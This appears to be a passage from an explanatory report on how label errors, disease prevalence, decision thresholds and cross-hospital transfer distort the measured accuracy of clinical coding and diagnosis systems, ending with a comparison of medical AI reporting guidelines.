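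Other codes don't describe diseases. Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2025), in *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs*, tested models on ten frequent codes in MIMIC-IV, including codes for long-term drug therapy and the place where an injury happened. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, found that systems rarely retrieve the place codes, which coders add because the guidelines require them rather than in response to the note. A system that leaves out such a code makes a billing error but doesn't miss a diagnosis.

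A code can also have no support in the text the system reads. Coders at the MIMIC hospital worked from the full chart, but the public release leaves out many of the documents they used, as *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out. If only an unreleased consultation note mentioned a patient's kidney disease, every system would get a false negative for a diagnosis it couldn't have found.

Researchers sometimes add errors when they turn codes into labels. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) traces the labels in a public dataset of chest X-rays and patient data. The dataset's creators searched MIMIC-IV code titles for keywords, so "lung cancer" matched a malignant tumor anywhere in the body, and some matches were codes for family history, screening or vaccination. The labels came from one admission per patient, and only 36% of the X-rays belonged to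 that admission. Applying the same keyword rule to each X-ray's own admission changed 13% to 56% of the positive labels to negative, depending on the disease.

### How Searle and colleagues checked MIMIC-III

Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) published the best-known check of the MIMIC-III codes in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*. They estimated that recoding all 52,726 admissions with two coders would take about 115 weeks and cost $316,000, so they used software to look for missing codes.

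Searle and colleagues started with the doctor's list of diagnoses in the discharge summary, which they could extract from 92% of the summaries. This was a sensible place to look, because the CDC's rules say that coders should ordinarily code a diagnosis in the final diagnostic statement. The program MedCAT then recognized medical terms in these lists, including abbreviations such as "HTN" for hypertension, and converted them to ICD-9 codes. They limited MedCAT to the 400 most frequent codes, which made up 76% of all the codes assigned.

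The comparison sorted codes into three groups: those assigned by both MedCAT and the hospital, those assigned only by the hospital, and those found only by MedCAT. The researchers read 4,000 sampled lists from the hospital-only group, added 864 terms that MedCAT had failed to recognize, and ran MedCAT again. A qualified coder and a PhD student then checked up to ten of MedCAT's predictions per code. They judged 95.5% correct where the hospital had assigned the same code and 87.9% correct where it hadn't. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 for the first set and 0.80 for the second. (Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.) The researchers excluded codes that failed this check.

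For each of the ten codes the hospital assigned most often, between 0% and 35% of occurrences appeared to be missing. The most common code, for hypertension, was missing 3,312 times (16%). Longer diagnosis lists tended to have more missing codes (a correlation of 0.50). The researchers attribute this to coders having little time for complicated cases.

The 35% is the worst result among ten codes, not an average, but people often quote it without the words "up to". It also seems to be a share of the recorded cases. The 3,312 missing hypertension codes are 16% of about 20,700, roughly the number of times the hypertension code appears in MIMIC-III. If the 35% was calculated the same way, coders left out about 26 of every 100 true cases for that code.

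The real shortfall could be smaller, because about one in eight of the checked predictions without a matching code was wrong, and some apparently missing codes for unspecified blood infection had probably been replaced by more specific ones. It could also be larger, because MedCAT searched only the diagnosis list and would not find a disease that the doctor mentioned elsewhere and the coder overlooked. From that list, it found only about 16% of the hospital's assignments of the codes it could match. Searle and colleagues also left out cases that both MedCAT and the coders had missed, because finding them would have meant reading every note.

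### What later audits found

People who re-code the MIMIC charts disagree with the original codes even more. For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders reviewed 302 inpatient charts from MIMIC-III. They confirmed 2,370 of the 5,250 original codes (45.1%) and added 1,044 that the hospital hadn't recorded, which made up 31% of all the codes they considered right.

Much of this disagreement has causes other than coding mistakes. More than 37% of the charts had no operative notes, so the new coders couldn't confirm many of the procedure codes. These made up a third of the unconfirmed codes, and without them agreement would be about 55%. Coding rules had also changed since the original stays. But the new coders could see the original codes and looked again for evidence of any they had left out, which should have raised agreement.

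In *Read, Attend, and Code* (Kim and Ganapathi, 2021), two certified coders worked on 508 MIMIC-III discharge summaries and selected only 12.1% of the codes that the hospital had recorded. The paper's model, trained on the hospital's codes, found 55.2%. This mostly shows that the model had learned what one hospital tends to record, although the abstract says that it "reaches past the human-level coding baseline". The coders also had to choose from an unfamiliar on-screen list of 4,075 codes, and they had about 30 hours. Even if that means 30 hours each, they worked more than three times as fast as the 2.5 charts an hour that the paper calls typical, although a full chart is longer than a summary. Kim and Ganapathi concede in a footnote that neither set of codes is the absolute truth.

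Recent audits elsewhere are less alarming but still find many errors. Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, had experts re-code the main diagnosis in 445 records from a Malaysian teaching hospital without seeing the original codes. The original code was right in 76.4% of records overall, in 81% of those whose discharge summary clearly stated a main diagnosis, and in about 40% of the rest. The coders' experience made no significant difference, so clearer discharge summaries would probably improve accuracy more than hiring experienced coders would. In the MERLIN-DDx study of admission notes, clinicians confirmed 77% of the reference diagnoses they reviewed.

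Codes appear more accurate when researchers collect them over several years. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, reviewed charts from the health system of the University of California, Los Angeles, for 23 chronic conditions. On average, 90% of patients with at least one code for a condition had it. The lowest figure was 63%, for an overactive thyroid. Some wrong codes came from test orders, because the software requires a diagnosis with each order and has no code for "under investigation". These results are reassuring for studies of chronic disease, but they don't show whether the codes for a single hospital stay are complete.

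### How missing codes change the error rates

Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes describe a patient with some condition, and coders record it for 65 of them. System C finds 80 of the 100 cases, detecting coded and uncoded ones equally well. System D finds 60 of the 65 coded cases but only 10 of the 35 uncoded ones. Neither system flags a patient who doesn't have the condition.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
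| Coded cases found, of 65 | 52 | 60 |
| Uncoded cases found, of 35 | 28 | 10 |
| Measured recall | 80.0% | 92.3% |
| Measured false-negative rate | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| True false-negative rate | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Measured precision | 65.0% | 85.7% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

System C's measured recall is right, because the coded cases are a fair sample of all the cases. Its precision looks poor only because 28 correct flags have no matching code. Its measured F1 is therefore 0.72 instead of 0.89.

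System D is worse than System C, since it misses ten more patients, but it looks better on every measured figure. It makes the same omissions as the coders, so the codes hide most of its misses. If coders record a share c of the true cases, then

true false-negative rate = c × m + (1 − c) × u

where m is the miss rate among coded cases and u is the miss rate among uncoded ones. A test against codes measures only m. For System D, c is 0.65 and m is 7.7%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5% (if the system found every uncoded case) to 40% (if it found none). No amount of extra test data with the same kind of labels would narrow that range.

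Many real systems probably resemble System D to some degree. A classifier trained on a hospital's codes also learns which conditions the hospital's coders tend to skip, and both the classifier and the coders can easily overlook a brief mention deep in a long note. A language model with no training on those codes may behave more like System C. Yock and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the MIMIC-IV codes make absolute F1 scores uncertain, but the systems' ranking is also uncertain if some learned the coders' habits and others didn't.

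Codes without support in the text have the opposite effect and raise the measured miss rate. If another 20 notes had a code for the condition but nothing in the text to suggest it, System C would rightly flag none of them, and its measured recall would fall from 80% to 52/85, or 61%. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a plausible miss rate doesn't prove that the labels are good.

### Why reviewing only the disagreements isn't enough

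In adjudication, experts read the notes where the system and the codes disagree and decide which is right. This corrects the measured precision. For System D, the experts would find that all ten patients counted as false positives have the condition.

But the measured miss rate moves further from the true rate of 30%. System D now has 70 true positives and five known misses, so its measured false-negative rate falls from 7.7% to 5/75, or 6.7%. The other 25 missed patients have neither a flag nor a code, so nobody reads their notes. A review of flagged notes alone can't find missed patients either. For example, the clinicians who reviewed the San Diego sepsis alarm's false positives could learn that some were justified, but not how many infections the alarm had missed.

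To estimate the miss rate, reviewers also have to read a random sample of the notes that have neither a flag nor a code. The System D example has 925 such notes, 25 of which are hidden cases. If reviewers read 100 and find three cases, they can estimate about 28 among the 925, which gives a miss rate of about 32%. That is close to the true rate, but the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 54%, and a sample of 100 has roughly a 5% chance of containing no hidden cases. For a disease as rare as pulmonary embolism, reviewers would have to read far more notes.

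Reviewers can save effort by sampling more heavily from notes that mention relevant words or that the system scored just below its threshold. They then have to weight each note to reflect its chance of selection, or the result will be misleading.

The chart review by Kang and colleagues shows how much this weighting matters. They reviewed charts from patients without the codes as well as with them, and found colon polyps in about 13% of the charts with no polyp code. Around 39,000 of the 781,000 patients had a polyp code, so if 13% of the others had polyps too, the codes would identify only about 29% of cases. Kang and colleagues report a sensitivity above 80% for every condition, but this seems to describe the reviewed charts, where nearly half the patients had the code. The 29% is a rough estimate because the 13% comes from a few dozen charts, all from patients who already had a code for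 some other condition on the list.

Reviewers should also decide before they see anyone else's answer. Azzeri and colleagues hid the original codes from their experts. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models audit patient records, clinicians instead read reports from three models before giving their own verdicts, and the reference answers also came from those models. The clinicians agreed with the reference more often than with each other, which may partly be because they had read the models' reports.

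### What several annotators can and can't fix

Having two or three people label every note reduces careless errors, and it shows how much room there is for honest disagreement. That turns out to be a lot:

- Two people who coded diagnoses from outpatient letters chose exactly the same code 73% of the time, according to *Exploring the Consistency, Quality and Challenges in Manual and Automated Coding* (2023).
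- In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, a study of four Tasmanian hospitals, reviewers agreed 69.3% of the time on whether an existing code was accurate (a kappa of 0.52).
- The two clinicians in *CliniCARE-Bench* gave the same verdict in 80% of cases (a kappa of 0.69).

Coders agree much less when a patient has several diagnoses. *Leveraging Electronic Health Records in International Humanitarian Clinics for Population Health Research* covers 1,570 such visits. Two coders chose identical sets of codes for 13.7% of them, partly overlapping sets for 64.7% and entirely different sets for 21.7%. A third person settled the disagreements and, in 53 of the 340 visits with no overlap, chose a diagnosis neither coder had recorded.

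A majority vote removes errors only if the annotators make different ones. If each of three annotators independently misses 20% of cases, the majority misses about 10%. If all three miss the same cases, because the note is vague or they were trained to ignore that kind of condition, the majority still misses 20%.

Published agreement figures are also sometimes measured after coders have discussed their answers. Agreement among the MDACE coders on their first inpatient charts was 0.53, on a scale similar to kappa, and rose to 0.97 after they discussed their differences and a supervisor settled the rest. Motzfeldt and colleagues cite the 0.97 as evidence of quality, correctly labelling it as agreement after adjudication. It shows that the coders could reach a consensus, but 0.53 is a better guide to how far they would agree when working alone. Both figures come from only three charts. Some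 of the early disagreement was harmless, since the coders had marked the same fact in different places, but some came from codes for symptoms and causes of injury, which some coders skip because they aren't essential for billing.

### Evidence spans

An evidence span is a passage in a note that an annotator has marked as the reason for a code. With spans, researchers can leave out codes that have no support in the text and score systems only on diagnoses that a reader could have found. MDACE has 3,936 evidence spans for ICD-10 codes in its inpatient charts. About 87% are in discharge summaries, so a system that reads only those summaries would miss some of the evidence.

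To save time, the inpatient coders stopped marking spans once they had enough evidence for a code, so a system that cites an equally good passage elsewhere can look wrong. A second team marked all the evidence they could find, but they finished only 52 charts and worked on the separate codes that doctors use to bill for their own work. The inpatient spans cover 1,024 different codes and average fewer than four per code, which is far too few to estimate a miss rate for most diagnoses. The dataset's final code lists also include the original MIMIC codes that nobody could confirm, and these have no spans. A study that uses MDACE should therefore state whether it scored systems on every code or just the confirmed ones.

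A span also shows only that the note supports the diagnosis. If the doctor was mistaken, the label is wrong even when the note clearly supports it.

### Partial credit for near misses

A system's code sometimes differs only slightly from the recorded one. ICD codes form a tree, where longer codes are more specific versions of shorter ones, and hierarchical scoring gives credit for a nearby code. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, tested this on outpatient notes that two experts had coded, with a third step to settle disagreements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had an F1 of 43.0 when codes had to match exactly, 49.6 when they could differ at the last level and 53.8 when they could differ at the last two.

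Partial credit can also change which system looks best. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku scored lower than Sonnet on exact matches (41.6) but higher under both looser rules (51.3 and 54.6). The differences are small for a test of 120 notes, so neither model is clearly better.

The case for partial credit is that human coders are inexact too. In the study of outpatient letters, which used SNOMED CT, a more detailed catalogue than the ICD, the two coders' agreement rose from 73% to 90% when codes up to two steps apart counted as a match. Only 78% of the human codes and 61% of the computer's matched the reference exactly, but reviewers judged 98% and 88% acceptable, so exact matching made both look worse than they were. But the reviewers judged only the codes they were given, so this kind of check can't find missing diagnoses either.

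Whether a nearly correct code deserves credit depends on how the code will be used. Mustafa and colleagues found that one model had an F1 of 41% for heart attack as the main diagnosis when only the broad category counted, and 0% when the type also had to be right. The category might be enough for an alarm that calls a cardiologist, but a billing department needs the full code and would have to redo every one.

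Closeness in the tree is also a poor guide to medical similarity. I11.0 is hypertensive heart disease with heart failure and I11.9 is the same disease without it, so a scorer that ignores the last digit would give full credit to a system that missed the heart failure. Yuan and colleagues describe a model that coded right knee pain for a patient whose left knee hurt. The two codes differ by one digit, but the error could matter a great deal to a surgeon. Conversely, a clot in the lung and a clot in a deep leg vein are in different categories (I26 and I82), although doctors usually treat both with the same drugs.

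Many studies cut codes to three characters, which is the most lenient form of hierarchical scoring because it counts a wrong code in the right category as fully correct. This is reasonable for codes with too few cases to score separately. For dangerous diagnoses, it would be safer if clinicians listed in advance which codes count as equivalent, and if studies reported the exact-match miss rate alongside the more lenient one.

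## Whether scores hold when thresholds and disease frequency change

Even if every reference label were correct, a score from one hospital might not hold at another. Hospitals differ in how common each disease is and how doctors write notes, and they can run the same software with different decision thresholds.

### How precision and F1 depend on prevalence

System B in the running example flags 90% of the notes with a pulmonary embolism and about 4% of the others. The table keeps those rates fixed and changes only how common the disease is. It also gives the F1 of System A, which flags 10% of the notes with an embolism and 0.1% of the others.

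| Prevalence | System B precision | System B F1 | System A F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 18.4% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 71.2% | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 0.93 | 0.18 |

At a prevalence of 10%, 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot. System B finds 90 of them and wrongly flags about 36 of the other 900, so 71% of its flags are correct. The general formula is

precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

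Prevalence can also change which system has the higher F1. System A scores higher when prevalence is below about 0.4%, because the number of false flags from System B hardly falls as clots become rarer.

A developer who tested System B on equal numbers of patients with and without clots could correctly report a precision of 96%. At a hospital where 1% of patients have clots, 82% of the system's flags would be wrong. Each hospital can put its own prevalence into the formula if a study reports recall and the false-positive rate, but not if it reports only F1.

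### Why recall and specificity change too

The formula works only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and often they don't. Prevalence isn't part of the definition of either rate, but patients on a ward where a disease is common usually differ in other ways too, and those differences can change both rates.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The model comes from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, and uses structured data such as vital signs instead of notes. Among emergency patients whom triage staff rated "less urgent", 0.1% had sepsis and the model's AUROC was 0.95. Among those who needed immediate care, 18.2% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.74, probably because most of these patients look seriously ill whether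 or not they have sepsis. AUPRC rose from 0.04 in the first group to 0.34 in the second, but random guessing would also have scored far higher in the second group.

Differences in how doctors write can have a similar effect. "PE" is a common abbreviation for pulmonary embolism, but in many notes it is the heading of the physical examination. A system that learned the first meaning at one hospital could wrongly flag many patients at another.

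The error rates also depend on who counts as having the disease. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The model ranked patients best under the definition used in Medicare's hospital quality reports, with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 under the research definition the hospitals had used to train it. But its AUPRC was higher under the research definition (0.24 compared with 0.16), which more than twice as many patients met.

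Coding habits affect the scores of note-based systems in the same way. Suppose coders at one hospital record obesity whenever a note mentions it, while coders at another record it only when it affects treatment. The same predictions will then result in more misses at the first hospital and more false positives at the second.

### How developers set thresholds

The usual default threshold is 0.5, but a system may almost never assign a rare disease a probability that high. Systems A and B could even be the same classifier, with the threshold for pulmonary embolism set at 0.50 in one and 0.05 in the other.

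*Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* used a threshold of 2% to predict which patients would develop a blood clot in hospital. The models missed roughly 30% to 36% of the patients who developed a clot, and only about one in ten flagged patients developed one. At a threshold of 50%, the models would probably have flagged hardly anyone. With the same 2% threshold, the neural network flagged 8.7% of patients and the random forest flagged 13.9%.

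Developers who tune a threshold often pick the one with the highest F1 on a separate set of notes. They can use one threshold for all diagnoses or a separate one for each. A hospital can instead set the threshold based on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

### Why the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that if a system's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. F1 equals 2TP / (notes with the disease + notes flagged), where TP is the number of true positives. Flagging another note whose probability of disease is s adds 2s to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if s is more than half the current F1. The system should therefore start with the most probable notes and keep flagging until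 the next probability is below half the F1 it has reached.

F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold that maximizes it is never above 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only for a perfect system. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) gives the upper limit on the best threshold for F-beta as 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.2 for F2. Leaving the threshold at its default can therefore lower F1 substantially. In an artificial example with 100,000 cases from *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), tuning the threshold raised the best F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%.

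Strangely, the rule means that a system with no information about a disease maximizes F1 by flagging every patient. Such a system can only assign each patient a probability equal to the prevalence, which is 1% for pulmonary embolism in the example. If it flags all 1,000 patients, its F1 is 0.0198, so the threshold is half of that, or 0.0099. Every patient's 1% is just above this threshold.

Lipton and colleagues trained a system to tag medical articles with 26,853 subject terms and set a threshold for each term to maximize macro F1. The system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The best F1 it could reach for "Platypus" was below 0.0005, so the threshold for that term was close to zero.

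Maximizing micro F1 has the opposite effect. If a system's best micro F1 is 0.60 and its probabilities are calibrated, a single threshold for all codes should be about 0.30. The system will then never flag a disease for which its probabilities carry no information. The same probabilities can produce many flags for a disease or none, depending on which average the developer maximized.

### Why tuning on the test notes inflates the score

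Suppose a system gives random scores to 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a pulmonary embolism. If the threshold is set in advance, the system's expected F1 is at most about 0.02. But there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one of the ten highest scores belongs to a patient with an embolism. A developer who knew the diagnoses could then set the threshold just low enough to flag that patient, and F1 on these notes would be at least 0.10. The system would still do no better than chance on new notes.

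On a list of 100 such diagnoses, about ten would get this undeserved boost, which would raise macro F1. A single threshold for the whole list is less vulnerable because it is chosen using far more cases. Lipton and colleagues call this problem a "winner's curse". In their simulations, tuning with a million examples still tended to pick the wrong threshold for very rare labels.

The remedy is to choose thresholds on separate notes and fix them before the test. But a comparison is still unfair if one system has been tuned much more than the other. In *Parameter Selection*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) reexamined CAML, a 2018 coding model. Its developers had chosen its training settings for the full code list and reused them for the 50 most common codes. Choosing the settings again for those 50 codes raised micro F1 from 0.614 to 0.684, a higher score than those of most later systems reported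 to beat CAML.

### Comparing classifiers with language models that have no threshold

The June 2026 study of post-trained language models by Wang and colleagues raises a similar question of fairness. Each classifier had one threshold, tuned for micro F1 on separate notes, while the generative models had none. The researchers first fine-tuned the generative models on notes paired with the correct codes, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded each answer by its F1 for that note. The table gives results on MIMIC-III for the best classifier, PLM-ICD, and for Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two generative models.

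| Codes | System | Codes missed | Precision | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | PLM-ICD | 41.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Full list | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 60.7% | 55.0% | 45.8% |
| Full list | Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning | 48.6% | 62.8% | 56.5% |
| 50 most common | PLM-ICD | 31.9% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| 50 most common | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| 50 most common | Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 75.6% | 73.6% |

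Reinforcement learning had some of the same effect as raising a threshold. On the 50 common codes, it made the model assign fewer codes, which raised precision and F1 but also meant the model missed more codes. The final model was therefore tuned for almost the same measure as the classifiers, so comparing them on micro F1 seems reasonable.

Scores are harder to interpret for models that were only prompted. When Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, 61.5% of the codes it gave for the 50-code test were correct, but it found only 5.8% of the recorded ones. A good classifier with a very high threshold could have similar scores. The prompt also didn't list the 50 codes. The micro F1 of 10.6% shows that this setup is useless for coding, but it doesn't measure how well the model can identify the patients' diagnoses.

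Macro F1 may understate how well the classifiers perform, because their single threshold was tuned for micro F1. PLM-ICD already has a higher macro F1 than the final Qwen3-4B model on the full MIMIC-III list (28.3% versus 19.4%). Separate thresholds might widen the gap, since they raised another classifier's macro F1 by more than seven points in the CliniBench study.

A fairer test would set the classifier's threshold to match the generative model's precision and then compare miss rates. On the full list, the two systems already have similar precision and PLM-ICD's miss rate is seven percentage points lower, so it is probably the better system there. On the 50 common codes, the final generative model has both higher precision and a lower miss rate, so moving the threshold is unlikely to put PLM-ICD ahead at that precision.

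A hospital that wanted to find 90% of the codes could lower the classifier's threshold, but this would produce more false flags. The generative model has no such threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest training with rewards that favor recall. Another option is to ask the model for several answers and keep any code that appears in enough of them.

### Note-based systems at other hospitals

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The system reads the short notes that triage nurses write in emergency departments and flags patients who have harmed themselves. The researchers developed it at a large Melbourne hospital, chose the threshold that maximized F1 (0.32) and kept that threshold fixed.

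| Test notes | Cases missed | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, 2012–2017 | 21% | 21% |
| Same hospital, 2018–2021 | 24% | 23% |
| Regional hospital, 2012–2021 | 27% | 29% |

Self-harm was slightly more common at the regional hospital (1.7% of visits compared with 1.4%), so precision should have risen there if the error rates had stayed the same. Instead, the published figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.3% to about 0.5%. The paper rounds specificity to 1.0 at both hospitals, which hides the change.

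Rozova and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to differences in language and in the cases. Poisoning seemed to be more common at the regional hospital, where the notes were also about twice as long. Local training data helped, but a model trained only on regional notes needed six years of notes to match the original performance. The researchers estimate that labelling those notes takes 6,320 hours.

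How much the decline matters depends on how the system is used. For public health statistics, misses and false flags nearly cancel out, so the system would flag about 103 regional notes for every 100 true cases. It also finds far more cases than emergency department diagnosis codes, which Rozova and colleagues say catch fewer than 40% of cases in Australia and Canada. But missing 27% of patients is much more serious if the flag is meant to get them help, and the researchers say the system needs to improve before clinicians use it.

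Scores for coding systems can drop more between hospitals. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) describes a language model trained on discharge summaries from one Taiwanese hospital. On later notes from that hospital, its micro F1 was 0.779, and it got the main diagnosis wrong for 27% of patients. At a second hospital, the figures were 0.636 and 43%. The paper says the system "generalizes effectively", which seems generous. The first hospital's scores may also be inflated, because its coders assigned the reference codes after the hospital had started using the system, and its suggestions could have influenced them. Older kinds of models did much worse at the second hospital, all missing more than 80% of the codes.

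Training a system on one set of records and testing it on another sometimes works well in only one direction. *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (2025) tested diagnostic systems on records from another country. The system trained on MIMIC left the right diagnosis out of its top five for 37% of the foreign patients, compared with 44% for an ordinary language model. But the system trained on the foreign records left it out for 62% of MIMIC patients, worse than the ordinary model's 56%. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* also found that results differed by direction between two Boston hospitals.

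Scores can even be higher at the new site. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports better accuracy on outside tumor records than on its own test set. As the paper notes, this doesn't show that the models code better on outside data in general. The averages from the two sites may also cover different diseases. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* reports an average F1 of 0.78 for heart scan reports from another site, slightly below the original result. That average leaves out two of the 31 conditions because they never occurred in those reports.

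One or two outside hospitals are too few to show how badly a system might do at the next one. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, isn't about note-based systems, but it gives some idea of how much miss rates can vary. The average miss rate was 19% in its main analysis and 32% in outside tests. Its 95% prediction interval for the miss rate in a new setting runs from 6% to 75%, even though the average AUROC in the outside tests was 0.91.

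### The Epic sepsis alert

The best-known model that failed to transfer is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which the company released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. In an outside validation, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The studies in that review used three different alert thresholds, so their miss rates aren't directly comparable.

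Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had trained it on its own patients. Its AUROC was higher than the first version's at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

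The thresholds still didn't transfer between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

Precision at these thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%, and prevalence doesn't explain the difference. Sepsis was more common in the Michigan data than at MetroHealth in Cleveland (4.1% compared with 1.8%), but precision was lower at Michigan (13% compared with 20%). This is because the false-positive rate was about 17% at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in hospitals with more complicated patients, and when it starts during the stay instead of before arrival.

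The study also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed raises the miss rate there from 40% to about 58%.

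## What journal reporting guidelines ask for

Readers can correct the Epic model's miss rate at Michigan only because the researchers reported how many patients they left out. Medical journals use reporting guidelines to get authors to include this kind of detail.

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper should disclose. Before submitting the paper, authors note where each item appears in it. *The STARD reporting checklist*, from the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues guidelines for health research, also requires them to give a reason for anything they leave out.

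These guidelines set no pass mark and don't specify which metric to use. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) says its checklist is for transparent reporting, not for judging quality. A study can therefore follow every item and still describe a bad system or a badly designed test.

Guideline developers usually choose checklist items by polling experts. Collins and colleagues started with 65 candidate items, ran two rounds of surveys with 170 and 200 respondents, and held a meeting to vote on the disputed items. The final checklist has 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems. Ben Van Calster and Lena Maier-Hein, who lead the two rival approaches to choosing measures, both co-wrote it. They probably found it easier to agree on a checklist that leaves the choice of measure open.

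### Which guideline applies to which study

Five guidelines cover most studies of systems that predict diagnoses:

- **STARD-AI** is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a test's answers with a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, published it in September 2025. It adds or changes 18 items in the general STARD checklist from 2015.
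- **TRIPOD+AI** (April 2024) is for studies that develop or test a prediction model, whether the model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease now or will get it later.
- **TRIPOD-LLM** is for studies of language models in health care. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, adapted it from TRIPOD+AI, which mainly concerns models that don't generate text.
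- **DECIDE-AI** is for the first, small-scale use of a decision-support system with real patients. According to Collins and colleagues, its scope includes safety and human factors, meaning how people work with the system.
- **CONSORT-AI** is for randomized trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to the standard checklist for trials.

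More than one guideline may apply to a study. If System A is a classifier and researchers test it on 1,000 old notes, both STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI apply, because the study measures diagnostic accuracy and also evaluates a prediction model. If System A is a language model, TRIPOD-LLM applies too. Once doctors start to see its alerts, DECIDE-AI applies, and if the researchers randomly assign wards to get the alerts or go without them, CONSORT-AI applies.

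### PROBAST+AI judges the study instead of the report

PROBAST+AI looks similar to these checklists, but reviewers use it to judge whether a study's design is likely to have distorted its results. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) contains 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it.

Suppose a developer tests System B on equal numbers of patients with and without a pulmonary embolism and reports a precision of 96%. A paper that describes this test set honestly can satisfy TRIPOD+AI. It would do badly on PROBAST+AI, which includes a question about whether researchers who corrected for a disease's rarity tested the model on uncorrected data.

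PROBAST+AI also comes closer to recommending particular measures. Reviewers have to judge whether the study evaluated performance appropriately, and the examples of appropriate evaluation are calibration, discrimination (how well the model separates patients with the disease from those without) and net benefit. A coding study that reported only micro and macro F1 would have difficulty meeting this standard.

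Two of the questions are awkward for systems that read clinical notes. One is whether the model's inputs would be available when the model is meant to be used. A system meant for the emergency department fails this if researchers test it on discharge summaries. The other is whether people determined the outcome without using the model's inputs. Hospital coders assign codes from the same notes the system reads, so a strict reviewer would have to answer "no" for nearly every coding study. That objection is fair if the aim is to find disease, because the same note can mislead both the coder and the system. It makes little sense for billing, where the code is supposed to summarize the notes.

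### What the three main checklists cover

The table compares STARD-AI, TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM on the matters that affect error rates most. The item numbers are in brackets.

| Topic | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measures | Methods for estimating or comparing accuracy (18) | All measures and plots, with reasons (12e) | Evaluation metrics (7c), results on prespecified metrics (17) |
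| Thresholds | Definition, reasons and whether prespecified (15c) | Reasons and method of choice, in development studies only (15) | Reasons and method of choice, for classification and forecasting (6e) |
| Confidence intervals | Yes (31) | Yes (23a) | No item |
| Reference labels | Full description, reasons and cut-offs (16a–c) | Definition, assessors and blinding (8a–c) | Annotators, instructions and agreement (8a–c) |
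| Class imbalance | Whether the disease is distributed as in the intended patients (28) | Any correction, with reasons and recalibration (13) | Handling of imbalanced data (5e) |
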